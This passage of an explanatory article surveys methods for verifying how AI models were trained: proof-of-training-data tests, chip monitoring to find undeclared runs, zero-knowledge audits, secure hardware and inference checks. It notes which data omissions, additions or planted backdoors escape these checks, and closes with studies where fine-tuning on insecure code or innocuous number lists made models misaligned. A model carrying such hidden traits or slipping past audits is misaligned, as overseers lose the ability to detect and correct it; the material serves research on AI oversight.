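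If 2% of the texts fall below the threshold, the developer skipped at most about 20% of the segment. In tests on GPT-2, a 1% sample of the data was enough to distinguish honestly reported segments from those with even small omissions. A high upper bound doesn't prove that data is missing, but the verifier can use it to choose which segments to rerun.

Undisclosed extra data are harder to find, because the verifier can't measure M for texts it doesn't have. Choi and colleagues added either 5% computer code or 50% more web text to one segment of the GPT-2 run. Measuring M showed nothing unusual, but the weights moved further than in neighbouring segments, and rerunning the segment on only the declared data gave weights that differed from the checkpoint by more than the normal variation.

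Smaller additions can escape both checks, and the researchers say their method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. It might catch a company that filled 5% of a segment with hospital archives, but it would probably miss a few thousand patient notes among billions of documents.

Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests take 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not including reruns of training segments. Their GPT-2 run had 18 equal segments, so rerunning one would add 5.6%. Saving checkpoints more often would reduce the compute needed for each rerun but take more storage.

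The method also requires the developer to have all the training data before training starts. This means it can't check reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training answers during training. Even a perfect check of pretraining would miss much of how companies train reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1.

### Finding undeclared runs

A transcript covers only the run that the company chose to declare. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes how governments could look for the others by monitoring the specialised chips that large training runs need. The plan has three parts:

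1. Each chip's built-in software occasionally saves a copy of the network weights in its memory and stores a hash of them.
2. Developers keep a training transcript for every run, so that they can explain any saved weights an inspector finds.
3. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

Inspectors would choose chips at random, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. The number of chips they need to inspect depends on the chance q that a random chip took part in the run and saved its weights. To find at least one such chip with probability p, they need about

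s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors would have to check to find a run the size of Chinchilla's, which would take one NVIDIA H100 chip about 6,670 days. A company could finish it in 30 days with 222 of them. If the company owns 100,000, a random chip has a 0.22% chance of having taken part. If each chip saves its weights once every ten days on average, one that took part has a 95% chance of having saved them within the month. The chance q that a random chip both took part and saved its weights is therefore about 0.0021. For a 90% chance of finding the run, inspectors would have to check about 1,090 chips a month, or 13,300 a year.

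Larger runs are easier to find because they use more chips. For a run about 17 times the size of Chinchilla's, the number falls to 771 a year. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could monitor runs of that size worldwide; the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. The estimate assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and 1,000 inspections a year per inspector. If there were 50 million chips, monitoring runs of the same size would take about five times as many inspectors.

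Shavit didn't build this system and presents it as a design with unsolved problems. The chips run other programs, such as climate models, and their software can't reliably identify which programs are training a network. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. The plan also needs a reliable way to verify transcripts, which the tests by Choi and colleagues only partly provide. To protect trade secrets, the company would give inspectors only hashes and reveal the transcript itself inside a computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

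### Proofs that keep the data hidden

A company could use a zero-knowledge proof to answer an auditor without showing anyone its data. The proof is a short file that lets a reader verify that someone did a stated computation correctly, without revealing the private inputs. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues built ZkAudit, which produces such proofs for training (*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, 2024).

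The company first publishes hashes of its data and final weights, along with a proof that training on those data produced those weights. An outsider proposes an audit function, such as a program that searches for patient notes. The company runs this function on the same hidden data and publishes the result with a second proof. This would suit the medical-records claim well, because the company couldn't secretly search a different dataset. The search program could still miss records, as it could in an ordinary audit.

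The proofs use whole-number arithmetic, so the system multiplies each decimal by a scale factor, such as 2¹⁵, and rounds the result. Sums of whole numbers don't depend on their order, which avoids the rounding problem that forces proof-of-learning to use a tolerance. But the company has to train in this arithmetic from the start, because it can't prove an ordinary bfloat16 run afterwards.

Even simple operations need special treatment. The proof system has no division, so to show that b is a/c rounded to the nearest whole number, ZkAudit proves that

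2a + c = 2cb + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c

For 7/4, this gives 14 + 4 = 8 × 2 + 2, so b = 2. Always rounding down would be simpler but lowered ImageNet accuracy by up to 11.3 percentage points. With proper rounding, models fine-tuned on three image datasets lost only 0.5 to 0.7 points compared with ordinary training.

Checking a proof takes about 10 milliseconds, but producing one takes far longer. For MobileNet v2, a small image classifier, proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, depending on the precision. At the highest precision, a single machine would need about 13 years to prove one pass over ImageNet's 1.28 million images.

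Waiwitlikhit and colleagues therefore worked with much smaller datasets. They ran the training in full but estimated the cost of the proofs instead of producing every one. A copyright audit of a model trained on 1,020 flower photographs came to $108. An audit of a film recommender, which required training the model twice, came to $8,456.

Kaizen, another system from 2024, proves the training of deep networks. According to Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, it doesn't implement softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. Language models use softmax in attention and in choosing the next token, so a proof of their training has to include it or an approximation.

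Newer work concentrates on fine-tuning, where the developer changes far fewer weights. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) freeze a public language model and prove only the updates to a small LoRA addition. They report that proving a step with 2,048 tokens takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds, and checking the final proof takes less than 0.2 seconds. At that rate, proving 1,000 steps would take about 5 to 9 hours.

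These times need independent confirmation. Proving a training step reportedly takes less time for the language model than for MobileNet, which is surprising because a language model does far more arithmetic on 2,048 tokens than MobileNet does on one image, even when most of its weights are frozen. The proof also does not cover how the public model was pretrained. If that model had learned from medical records, an auditor would see only that the fine-tuning added none.

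### Certificates from secure hardware

A company could also run its training program in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that isolates the program from the rest of the machine. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that such hardware can certify that a particular program produced a particular output from a particular input, while keeping all three secret if necessary. The chip runs the program in the usual way, so it avoids the enormous amount of extra computation that a zero-knowledge proof requires.

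The auditor then has to trust the chip. Shavit warns that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, which is why his plan includes inspections. Most such attacks leave physical damage, so sealed packaging and random visits could make them risky. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematical assumptions instead of a trusted chip, so it is just as convincing when the company owns the computer.

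### Checking answers is easier

Checking that a chatbot's answers came from the audited weights is much easier than checking how those weights arose. The company would record the prompt, the answer and the seed used to pick tokens. An auditor with the weights could then recompute some of the answers with deterministic software and require an exact match. Such software already exists, including Zhang and colleagues' method.

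Checking a model's answers is easier than checking its training, partly because the weights stay fixed while the model answers questions. A rounding difference in one answer can't affect the next, whereas errors in one training step carry into later steps. The auditor also needs no training data or backward pass. Since the answer is already complete, the auditor can compute the probabilities of all its tokens in one pass instead of generating them one at a time.

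Cryptographic proofs also covered inference before training. Researchers could already prove that a realistic image classifier's forward pass was computed correctly when Waiwitlikhit and colleagues began work on ZkAudit. To prove training as well, the team had to add the backward pass and more precise arithmetic.

Companies keep many versions of a model, so an auditor could use this check to confirm that the public chatbot runs the version that passed the audit rather than a customised one. The auditor would still learn nothing about how either version was trained.

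### How far the tests have gone

| Method | What researchers tested | Main cost to the developer or auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | ResNet-20 and ResNet-50 | storing checkpoints and rerunning segments |
| Proof-of-training-data | GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, Pythia with up to 1 billion | 1.3% of training, plus reruns |
| Chip monitoring | nothing yet, only a design | new chip features and hundreds of inspectors |
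| ZkAudit | MobileNet v2 and a small recommender | up to 328 seconds per image per step |
| Verifiable fine-tuning | LoRA additions to a language model | 17 to 31 seconds per step, as reported |

The largest model in the tests of training data had 1 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's largest V4 model has 1.6 trillion. Rerunning segments of training should scale better than the other methods, because the compute it needs stays a fixed share of the original run's. But the verifier would need a cluster able to train the model, and few organisations outside the leading companies have one.

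None of these experiments involved a frontier developer proving to an outsider how it trained a model. Brundage and colleagues place tamper-evident records in their highest proposed assurance level, which they did not yet consider feasible. Developers may use similar checks internally, as DeepSeek does for debugging, but internal checks give outsiders no evidence.

Shavit suggests that companies save transcripts of their large runs and publish the hashes now, without waiting for better methods. A hash reveals nothing useful to competitors and costs almost nothing to publish. It wouldn't show that the transcript was true when the company made it, but it would prevent the company from rewriting its records after a dispute begins, and an auditor could test the transcript years later with whatever methods exist by then.

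### Valid proofs of harmful training

Like an exact rebuild, all these methods can show that a developer followed a stated procedure, but not that the procedure was a good one. Allen and colleagues similarly note that secure hardware can certify which website a program fetched a weather report from, but not that the report is accurate. ZkAudit's proofs also remain valid even if someone has planted harmful examples in the training data.

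Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and the model became broadly misaligned. A flawless proof of that training would have confirmed the starting weights, the examples and every update without revealing the misalignment. An auditor who read the examples might at least have become suspicious. In the experiment by Cloud and colleagues, the examples were harmless-looking lists of numbers, and an auditor could have discovered the trait the model picked up from them only by questioning the finished model.
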